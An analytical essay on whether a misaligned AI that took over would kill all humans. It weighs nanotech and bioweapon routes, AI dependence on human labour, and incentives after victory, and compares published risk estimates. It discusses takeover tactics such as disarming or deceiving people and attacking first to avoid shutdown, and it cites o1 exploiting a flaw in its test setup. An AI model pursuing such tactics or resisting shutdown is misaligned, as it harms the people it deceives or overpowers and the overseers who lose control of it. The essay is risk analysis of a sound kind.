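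*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 post by a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, examines the idea. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" appears to be Yudkowsky's own invention, and a search of academic papers found no matches, but there is real research behind the idea. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 1991 thesis that tiny factories could one day assemble materials molecule by molecule, much as ordinary factories assemble cars. In the early 2000s a small group set out to build one. They wanted to push each molecule into place mechanically, whereas ordinary chemistry lets molecules bump into each other at random. They planned to show that this worked, then build complicated structures, then do it on a huge scale, and finally make a factory that could copy itself.

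The physicist found extreme engineering problems, which might be insurmountable in practice, and called the research fairly dead. One reader knew of two or three private companies still trying. The work is difficult partly because good simulations of such chemistry can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, and they cover only a small part of the process.

Defenders of the scenario replied that a patient AI could wait weeks or even years for a simulation, as long as nobody noticed and no rival got there first. They also argued that Drexler had chosen diamond partly because it was a difficult test case, so failure with diamond is weak evidence about other materials. Others pointed out that living cells already copy themselves, and that a designer might improve on them in ways that evolution never could. One sceptical reader objected that the idea was circular, because the AI might need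 far more computing power than now exists to invent the technology, and the technology might be the only way to get that much computing power.

Readers then discussed what would follow if Yudkowsky's example failed. One compared him to a passenger who keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The reader argued that he may be right, but the other passengers should now be a little less worried. A defender answered that the real warning was about a clever saboteur on board, and that the boilers were only one example of what the saboteur might do.

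Both have a point, and how much the failure matters depends on how many other methods there are. Suppose an AI has ten possible methods of overpowering humanity, each with an independent 20% chance of being feasible. The chance that at least one is feasible is 89%, and ruling one out lowers it only to 87%. With just two methods, ruling one out lowers the chance from 36% to 20%. The failure also weakens the argument more if the example was the best its supporters could find.

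The physicist's critique weakens the case for extinction by a moderately superhuman AI, which could not skip the many experiments this technology would require. The physicist never claimed to have refuted the danger of AI as a whole, and the critique applies less clearly to an AI far beyond human ability, because nobody can say with confidence what such an AI could invent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists nanoweapons among the long-term risks from weapons that advanced AI might improve, and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the near-term ones.

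### A trial with laboratory novices

An AI without robots would need people to do physical work for it, at least at first. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models helped people who had almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters, while the other could use only the internet.

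The participants tried five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
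| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group did progress further through the tasks, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI help made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

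The models often gave wrong answers on the most technical task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI group thought the models were less useful as it gained experience with them, while the group without them came to believe it was missing out.

The trial is good evidence that a high score on a written biology test doesn't translate directly into practical success. It is weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which would have made the work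 harder.

The trial is limited evidence about the ease premise mainly because it tested AI as an adviser to beginners. A moderately superhuman AI could hire or deceive trained scientists and check their results itself. The models have also improved since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, making something in a laboratory is a very early step toward killing everyone, and most of the beginners didn't get that far.

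### Power, chips and repairs

In RAND's disease scenario, the AI would endanger itself by killing the people who run the power grid and repair the data centres. The RAND team, quoted in The Sociable, thought the infrastructure that AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that attacked today would therefore not last long enough to go after the people the disease had missed.

The AI needs electricity every second, repairs every few days or weeks, and new chips only every few years. Suppose a tenth of its working chips fail each year and it can't replace any. Half would still work after six and a half years, and 1% after about 44 years. So an AI that could run on a small part of its original computing power might survive for decades without a chip factory, as long as something kept the power on and repaired the cooling. Robots that can repair a solar farm and a data centre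 would be enough, and they will probably exist well before robots that can make advanced chips from raw materials.

The Observatory criticises RAND for treating capable robots as necessary when an AI could hire humans or persuade them to help. This criticism is fair for the early stages, when workers might not know who employed them or why. It is weaker for the final stages, because money is worth nothing to people who expect to be killed. The AI could keep hiring people only while it could hide its plans from them.

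An AI in control could use force instead. Forced workers can work slowly, break things on purpose and pass messages, and those who believed the AI would kill them as soon as the robots were ready would have little to lose. The AI would need human or robot guards, and it would have to trust the people who maintained its power supply. It could reduce the danger by treating its workers well and keeping them ignorant, as the AIs do in Critch and Tsimerman's story. The survivors there don't notice the robot economy because they no longer have the power to investigate it.

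But an AI that depended on human labour would need far fewer than 8 billion people. Most people's work serves other people, for example by feeding, teaching or nursing them. Suppose ten million workers could run the mines, factories and power stations the AI needed, and each worker needed nine other people to provide food, housing and care. The AI would then need 100 million people, or a little over 1% of humanity. Its dependence would give it a reason to keep those people alive but not the rest, so dependence is a much better argument against extinction than against mass death.

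### When could robots take over the work?

To replace people entirely, robots would have to mine and refine metals, make chips and motors, generate power, repair all the machines involved and build more robots. Even if they could do 99% of this work, the system would stop without people to do the rest, unless the AI had stored enough of whatever was missing.

A reader of the nanotechnology post wondered why an AI that could make microscopic self-copying machines wouldn't start with larger ones, which ought to be easier. An industry run by robots would be one such larger machine, and it would not require any new physics. If 10,000 robots could double their number every year, there would be more than ten million after ten years, or after five years if they doubled every six months.

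Nobody knows when such an industry will be possible. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 companies own fleets of them that mine, manufacture and build more robots. The dates are illustrative and look early. A moderately superhuman AI would make this industry possible sooner, but people would still have to dig the first mines and build the first factories.

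The AI might not have to arrange any of this itself. Companies want cheaper labour, and governments want industries that don't rely on foreign workers or trade. In the stories about states and institutions, people build self-sufficient machine industries for these reasons, without any AI plotting to bring them about. An AI that wanted to be free of humans could do its job well and wait for people to build these industries.

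### Delay or prevention?

If an AI takes over before it can do without people, it has to keep them alive and under control until robots can replace them. During that time, people might win back control by cutting off its power, finding a flaw in its defences or building another AI to fight it. The table shows the chance that the AI is still in control when it no longer needs people, for different waiting times and yearly chances of a successful revolt. The figures are only illustrative.

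| Yearly chance that people regain control | 5-year wait | 10-year wait | 20-year wait | 40-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

If an AI's control is almost complete, its dependence on people only delays when it is free to kill them. But if its control is shaky and the robots that could replace people are decades away, people will probably have time to stop it. A moderately superhuman AI would be more likely to be in that position than a far more capable one. Dependence is therefore a stronger objection to the ease premise as proponents usually defend it, which is that even a moderately superhuman AI could easily kill everyone.

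Dependence on people might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, since a war could wreck the power stations and chip factories it needed. But it would not deter an AI that expected people to shut it down soon anyway, or human beings who used AI to kill as many people as possible. Either might cause the worst disaster in history by attacking before AI could manage without people. Such an attacker would still face the obstacles that RAND described, and some people would probably survive.

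## Would an AI that had already won gain by killing everyone?

Once an AI controls the world, people can no longer switch it off, so it already has most of what it could gain by killing them. The risk of being switched off therefore gives it a much stronger reason to take power than to kill people afterwards.

In the earlier calculation, an AI's goal had a 0.90 chance of success if the AI left people alone and a 0.99 chance if it killed them. The AI could instead disarm people, keep them away from weapons and powerful computers, and let them live. If this gave the goal a 0.989 chance, disarming people would raise that chance by 0.089, and killing them would raise it by only another 0.001.

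Suppose the AI also cares a little whether people live, on a scale where achieving its goal is worth 1. If its only options were to kill people or leave them alone, and it was sure it could kill them, it would spare them only if it valued their survival at more than 0.09. If it could disarm them instead, any value above 0.001 would be enough. The AI would still take over, and people would lose control of their future, but they would not die.

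An AI that is still fighting seems to have more to gain from killing everyone than one that has already won. Suppose an attempt to kill everyone would succeed 98% of the time, an attempt to disarm everyone would succeed 90% of the time, and people would destroy the AI if its attempt failed. The AI's chance of achieving its goal is then about 0.97 if it tries to kill everyone and 0.89 if it tries to disarm them. For disarming to be the better choice, human survival would have to be worth about 0.08 to the AI, eighty times as much as before. A moderately superhuman AI is more likely to be in this position than a far stronger one.

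Killing could also make a takeover harder. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt points out that sparing people might help an AI keep its human allies for a while. He has also argued that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, although coup leaders usually want people to rule, and an AI might not.

### Soares and Christiano

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would still kill them. Living things contain energy, and burning them would let the AI start its projects sooner. Soares recalls, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area. Starting sooner matters to an AI with goals in space, because the universe is expanding and every delay puts some galaxies permanently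 out of reach.

The far greater supply of energy elsewhere would not protect humanity. The AI could mine the Earth as well as the asteroids, as long as the Earth yielded more energy than it took to extract. It might also build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, which would block the Earth's sunlight and freeze the planet.

Soares's other reason is that people might build a rival AI. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments, arguing that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human for little more energy than the human's own body uses. That is plausible for an AI with a vast industry, but a moderately superhuman AI would have fewer guards to spare in its first years of power.

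The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have asked how much the AI would gain. He guessed that killing people would add between a billionth and a trillionth to its resources. The main drawback of sparing them is delay, since industry would have to grow more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, and he guessed that the delay would be about a month rather than a year.

When the gain is this small, almost any preference about people outweighs it, whether the AI wants them alive or dead. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People willingly spend far more on the environment, on distant strangers and on respect for gods they don't believe in.

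He did not conclude that people would be safe. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, and he thought three causes were each likelier than an indifferent AI's wish for resources:

- AIs at war with one another might strip the Earth to get ahead. A few days' lead adds almost nothing to the total resources available, but it can decide who gets them. Christiano considered this the likeliest cause of human extinction after a takeover.
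- A weak AI might kill many people while taking over, for example by carrying out threats.
- An AI might have goals that conflict with human survival in particular. It might want to turn the Earth into a data centre, be too impatient to wait a month, or simply dislike people.

The first two causes support the incentive premise, but only while someone can still challenge the AI. The third depends on what a particular AI wants, so it provides little evidence about most goals.

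Soares answered that he had not thought much about these questions and had meant only to explain what an indifferent AI would do. He doubted that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he expected one to gain a decisive lead quickly. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expected such an AI to replace people with an improved imitation, much as humans trying to preserve nature might redesign it to remove animal suffering.

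He also said that he cared much less about whether people got a small future on a spare asteroid than about losing the rest of the universe. Shulman objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will die. He argued that telling the public that death is nearly certain would mislead them if it is not. This complaint is fair because the argument's stated conclusion is that everyone dies.

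### A little sunlight

Some optimists argue that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) replies that having plenty does not make an agent give some away. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he could afford it.

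In the discussion of *The Sun is big*, readers noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. One added that asking to keep the sunlight they already have is a more sympathetic request for people to make than asking for a gift. These are good objections to Arnault as an example, but not to the point that an agent won't give up even a tiny amount for something it has no interest in. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, the Solar System wouldn't need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would power everyone alive, and far more sunlight than that falls on the Earth.

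Yudkowsky and Christiano contradict each other less than their tone suggests. An AI that would lose little by sparing people still needs a reason to spare them, but a very weak one is enough. The two disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a reason. Christiano could accept a probability as low as 50%, but not 10%, because he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that made complete indifference nearly certain.

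Greenblatt's estimate of how much an AI would lose by sparing people also assumes that it plans to use much of the universe and doesn't mind waiting. An AI confined to the Earth would give up a much larger share of its resources, because people farm so much land. An impatient AI would lose more too. If its concern for future results halved every year, a month's delay would lose it nearly 6% of what it valued, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt accepts that an impatient AI might not wait, but notes that it would also have less reason to take over and would be readier to make a deal.

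Another hope is that an AI would be easygoing and stop after taking a few gigawatts of sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that if an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He expects training on hard problems to make AIs persistent. His example is a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a second fault in the test setup, used it to start the program, and instructed the program to output the secret it was protecting.

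That example shows persistence at an assigned task, and an AI could be very persistent without wanting to enclose the Sun. But one AI without that ambition would not be enough to protect people. If several AIs shared power and one wanted rapid growth, Greenblatt expects that growth to happen unless the others stopped it or reached an agreement.

### How much kindness is enough?

Christiano expects an AI's values to be messy, so they could include some concern for the civilisation that built it. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that an AI trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not set out to create humans if none existed, but it would avoid harming those already here. Soares replies to this kind of hope that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making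 it safe.

A little kindness might also not be enough to keep people alive. In the discussion of *The Sun is big*, one reader imagined an AI that would pay a dollar for your survival. But air and food would cost more than that in an economy that was turning the Earth into solar collectors.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes made a related point by comparing the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the money on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still trade it for one more galaxy, even if it would have a billion galaxies either way. People are safe only if the AI sets aside a small share of whatever it owns for them, no matter how much more it could do with that share.

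Greenblatt replied that he meant this second kind of caring. He considers it fairly natural, since even people who try to do the most good overall probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics answered that this may be peculiar to human minds. This objection is serious because Christiano's examples of generosity that requires little sacrifice all come from humans, and an AI that adds up value across the universe might not behave like them.

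An AI that cared about people might still want the wrong thing, such as smiling faces, a simplified copy of humanity, or people kept as contented pets. In the discussion of *The Sun is big*, one reader complained that writers who expect AIs to keep people alive rarely mention that the result could be worse than death.

### Caution about other powerful agents

An AI with no concern for people might spare them because it expected someone else to care about them. It might one day meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or punish it for having killed them. It might also doubt that it had really won. Christiano suggests that humans could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that saw even a small chance that it was in such a simulation might be willing to use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive.

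A stranger version involves agents that can never meet. If many civilisations reason in similar ways, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. An AI might respect what distant civilisations care about because it expects agents like itself to respect its goals too. Christiano thinks this could make an AI care a tiny bit. Soares says the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

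Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell records of human brains to aliens. But this would not require keeping anyone alive, since the AI could scan people, kill them and store the files. Aliens trading with the AI might also prefer to buy other things.

Estimates of the chance that an AI would have any of these motives vary widely. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. One reader who accepted his general approach put it at no more than 10% to 15%, attributing most of that to aliens and only about 1% to preferences the AI had picked up in training. Nobody has evidence about aliens, and the behaviour of today's chatbots is only weak evidence about what an AI would want after taking over the world.

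### Trade with people

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein make a more practical case for peace in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They describe a conflict between humans and an AI of roughly human ability, which could win or lose a war. Human attacks include shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
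| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, fighting back yields 1,000 instead of nothing. If it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be shut down doesn't help much either, because people couldn't credibly promise to go on honouring it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People could then, for example, give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a disease. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking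 at the start.

Fear could still ruin this arrangement. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking first and nothing by waiting, so war remains stable even when both sides would earn more from trade. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game with one peaceful and one violent outcome. The peaceful outcome stops being stable once the AI expects to do at least as well by confronting people as by cooperating.

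Whether the AI prefers trade also depends on its patience. Salib and Goldstein leave patience out of the simple model and say that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. The AI could therefore discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer trade if exchanges were daily, but it could hardly discount the future at all if they were yearly.

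Real trade seems to make people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries and where there is less violence between the two groups today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, each side still needed the other or had to live beside it.

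Peace through trade also requires people to have something to sell. Selling land or metals works only until the AI has bought what it wants, so in the long run people must offer their labour. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still sell their labour even if AIs were better at every job, because of what economists call comparative advantage. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

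Yudkowsky accepts the principle but says it assumes that both parties go on existing. Suppose the accountant's office and food could support a second lawyer instead, and the first lawyer would receive everything the second one earned. Keeping the accountant saves the first lawyer $200 per hour of tax work, while replacing her would bring in $1,000 an hour. Horses were in the accountant's position after cars arrived. They could still work, but for many of them that work was worth less than their hay. Soares similarly argues that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners.

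Salib and Goldstein don't deny this. They exclude AIs strong enough to reliably overpower humanity from their argument, and they say that if human labour became worthless, an AI's best strategy would again be to seize what people have. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one of them wrote that "[t]here are no guarantees here", though both expect worthwhile trade to last longer than most people assume. Their proposal gives a moderately superhuman AI a reason not to start a war. An AI that had already won would decide for itself whether to respect anyone's property, so it would need some other reason to keep people alive.

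Giving AIs rights could also be dangerous. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) reports that some experts worry such rights would outlaw the off-switch people need if an AI becomes dangerous. It proposes balancing the AI's rights against those of humans and requiring due process. This would keep the off-switch, but an AI that expected to lose its case would still have some reason to attack first.

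### Estimates of the death toll

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then living would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He breaks this down by cause:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth makes the Earth unlivable or uses up what people need | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
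| The AI actively wants people dead, or altered beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The AI kills people to gain or keep power | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that industrial growth has not already caused extinction. The figure for industrial growth comes mostly from two guesses. One is the 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. The other is a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against other AIs or never gets round to acting on it. Together they give people about a 70% chance of surviving industrial growth. Greenblatt raises this slightly because some AIs might care about people much more or might not want rapid growth.

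His categories differ slightly from the ordinary meanings of the words. He counts people as dead if the AI rewires their brains against their will so thoroughly that they become someone else. He would also count people who lived in shelters while the oceans boiled as survivors. He defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years of the takeover.

Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, his estimates implied a one-in-three chance of extinction after a takeover. He later lowered his estimate there to a 20% chance that more than 99% of people would die, which is below the 25% he now gives for extinction alone. Shifts this large are normal for guesses about something unprecedented, and are a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as measurements.

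John Clark Levin, another writer on AI, replied in 2026 that the outcome would probably be close to one extreme or the other. His figures cover all futures with superintelligence, including those in which it never takes over:

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Under 1% of people die | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 8% |
| Everyone dies, or a tiny number survive as if in a zoo | 29% |

If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die on average. Greenblatt's average is 50%, which combines extinction with much milder outcomes, but he gives more weight than Levin to outcomes in between. In the futures where humanity survives a takeover, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average. Levin disagrees with him mainly about these intermediate outcomes, which Levin thinks are unlikely.

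Levin mainly argues that people would fight back. If the oceans began to boil, people would resist desperately until they defeated the AI or it exterminated them to end the threat. He expects few stable situations in which an AI kills billions and tolerates the rest. He also compares societies to hospitals in a pandemic, which hold deaths down until they are overwhelmed, when deaths can rise more than tenfold.

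This is persuasive if the fighting starts while people can still do serious damage. It is less persuasive if the AI disarms them first, because it then has little reason to kill people who can't hurt it. Levin thinks this would require an oddly precise amount of concern for people, enough for the AI to choose a harder, bloodless takeover but too little for it to mind killing billions by accident. But disarming people might not be harder, and an AI might do it simply because it was the safer plan.

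He also points to air crashes. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. The comparison fits a disaster that reaches everybody at once, such as the oceans boiling, better than it fits a disease, which might not reach people on remote islands.

Levin's last argument is that a rogue AI might not be rational. He observes that when current AIs defy people, they have usually become confused or slipped into a malicious role, and he expects some of this in more capable systems. An AI like that might kill everyone even if this left it much worse off, and it wouldn't be guided by calculations about billionths. This would be a real danger, but it doesn't support the incentive premise, since such an AI would kill people without gaining anything.

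## How do the premises combine, and who accepts them?

Greenblatt's figures for deaths assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over, so a probability for the whole argument also has to include the chance of a takeover. Several people have estimated the overall probability by splitting the path to disaster into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying. Their answers range from less than one in a million to 77%. Most of that gap is real disagreement, but some comes from how people divide up the path.

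### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith made the best-known calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith asked whether they would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He gave each step in the argument a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps had come true.

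| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable price | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
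| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Progress in AI could explain an increase of about that size. Companies are now racing to build more capable agents, so a reader today might treat the first two rows as nearly certain. Multiplying the other four then gives just under 10%.

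The incentive premise is part of the rows about building safe systems and seeking power. The ease premise applies to the step from $1 trillion of damage to a permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith gives this step a probability of only 40%, partly because $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage on that scale is a long way from defeating humanity. He also thinks a disaster of that size could lead to recalls, new laws and even international bans.

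All six steps could come true without anyone dying, because people could lose power permanently and live on. If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, Carlsmith's original 5% estimate implies a little over a 1% chance of extinction, and his later 10% estimate implies about 2.5%.

Carlsmith asks readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for each step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also worries about the influence of his friends and colleagues, many of whom work on the subject because it alarms them.

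### More steps, lower numbers

If five steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. For ten such steps, it is about 11%. So a sceptic could lower the estimate just by splitting each step in two and giving each half 80%. To keep the answer at 33%, each half would need about 89%. People may not make that correction, because very high probabilities feel overconfident. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

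The 33% also depends on the steps being independent. If all five are always true or false together, the chance that they are all true is 80%. If each step fails in a different fifth of the possible futures, they are never all true. So when each step has an 80% probability, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that safe AI is much harder to build, and then only a 10% chance that AI does $1 trillion of damage, mainly because they expect safety to be easy. They have counted their optimism about safety twice. They should instead assume that safety has turned out to be hard, and estimate how likely the damage is then. Carlsmith's estimate is 65%.

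He tried to check for such biases by reducing the argument to three steps and again got about 5%, though he admits that he had grown used to the longer version. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Their answers differ by a factor of about fifteen on the same steps, so the number of steps can't explain most of their disagreement.

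The table compares Carlsmith's answers for all six steps with those given by a group of superforecasters in 2023 and by three reviewers: Tarsney, Thorstad and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Tarsney | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable to build | 65% | 80% | 55% | 75% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 50% | 0.1% | 75% |
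| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the steps | 5% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| Own overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 65% |

The superforecasters thought the first three steps were more likely than Carlsmith did: that people would be able to build such systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to make. But they gave only a 5% chance that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, so their main doubt is close to doubting the ease premise. They also gave only a 40% chance that such a loss would be a catastrophe, but that is largely a question about values, and forecasting skill may not help much with it.

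Thorstad differs from the others mainly on how hard safety will be. He gives that step a probability of 0.1%, which lowers his total more than any of his other figures.

The last two rows show the effect of the form. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their answers to the steps. Some of this gap is harmless, because each figure is a group median, and the medians for the steps don't have to multiply to the median overall estimate. But this can't explain why Kokotajlo's overall estimate is also well above his product, since his figures come from one person. He had said he was worried about the multiple stage fallacy. An overall estimate can also exceed the product because a catastrophe could happen by a route that the six steps leave out.

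### One bad system would be enough

The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended a more ambitious conclusion, that humanity will permanently lose power to AI by 2100. In paraphrase, his argument runs:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
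5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The last step is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed whenever it tried. Anything that makes humanity hard to defeat therefore bears on the first step. For example, someone who thinks an AI could beat humanity on its own but would lose in a world full of loyal AIs should say that the AI isn't capable in Dung's sense.

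Steps 3 and 4 are easier to accept because they require only one dangerous system. If twenty developers each had an independent 10% chance of producing a misaligned AI this powerful, the chance that at least one would produce it would be 88%. But the developers' chances wouldn't be independent. If they all used the same method, it might work for everyone or fail for everyone, and the chance of at least one failure could be as low as 10%. Dung also thinks that the technology will spread until many groups can build such systems, and that some of them will be careless or malicious.

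Dung thinks extinction is the most likely way for humanity to lose power. He finds it hard to see why an advanced AI that didn't need human labour would keep powerless people alive. Christiano and Greenblatt have suggested several reasons it might, so a reader could accept all five steps and still reject his claim about extinction.

He also considers whether an AI's motives might be as messy as a person's, with many competing drives, any of which could make it reluctant to seize power. He concedes that we then can't cleanly infer that the AI would seek power, but replies that messy motives are no reason to expect kind ones. That is fair, but his argument also requires motives that lead an AI to act against humanity.

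### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. (Goldstein also co-wrote the proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts.) Instead of listing the steps to disaster, they list four ways for humanity to survive, along with an obstacle to each:

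- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. But progress has been fast, and a great deal of money and talent is going into it.
- Humanity bans the research. But the whole world would have to agree, although everyone involved would want the benefits.
- Powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying people. But resources are scarce and people plan to control the AIs, so conflict is likely.
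- People reliably detect and disable AIs that want to destroy them. But this safety system would have to be almost perfect.

The demand for near perfection comes partly from the period they consider, the next few thousand years. If such a system had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 95% over 3,000 years, compared with about 1% over a decade.

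Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed not only if everyone dies, but also if the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years or people lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They don't count a mild takeover in which AIs govern but leave people largely free.

For destruction to happen, all four ways of surviving have to fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, one after another, when a single head is enough to save humanity. They calculate the result for several imaginary people, each with different views about the coins:

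| Chance that this saves humanity, if the ways above it fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in safe goals | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| A ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Safe goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Detection and disabling | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

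Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view because each way of surviving faces a serious obstacle. Even a milder optimist who gave scientific barriers and a ban a combined 50% chance of success would have to be 90% sure that safe goals or detection would work if those failed, to keep the chance of destruction down to 5%.

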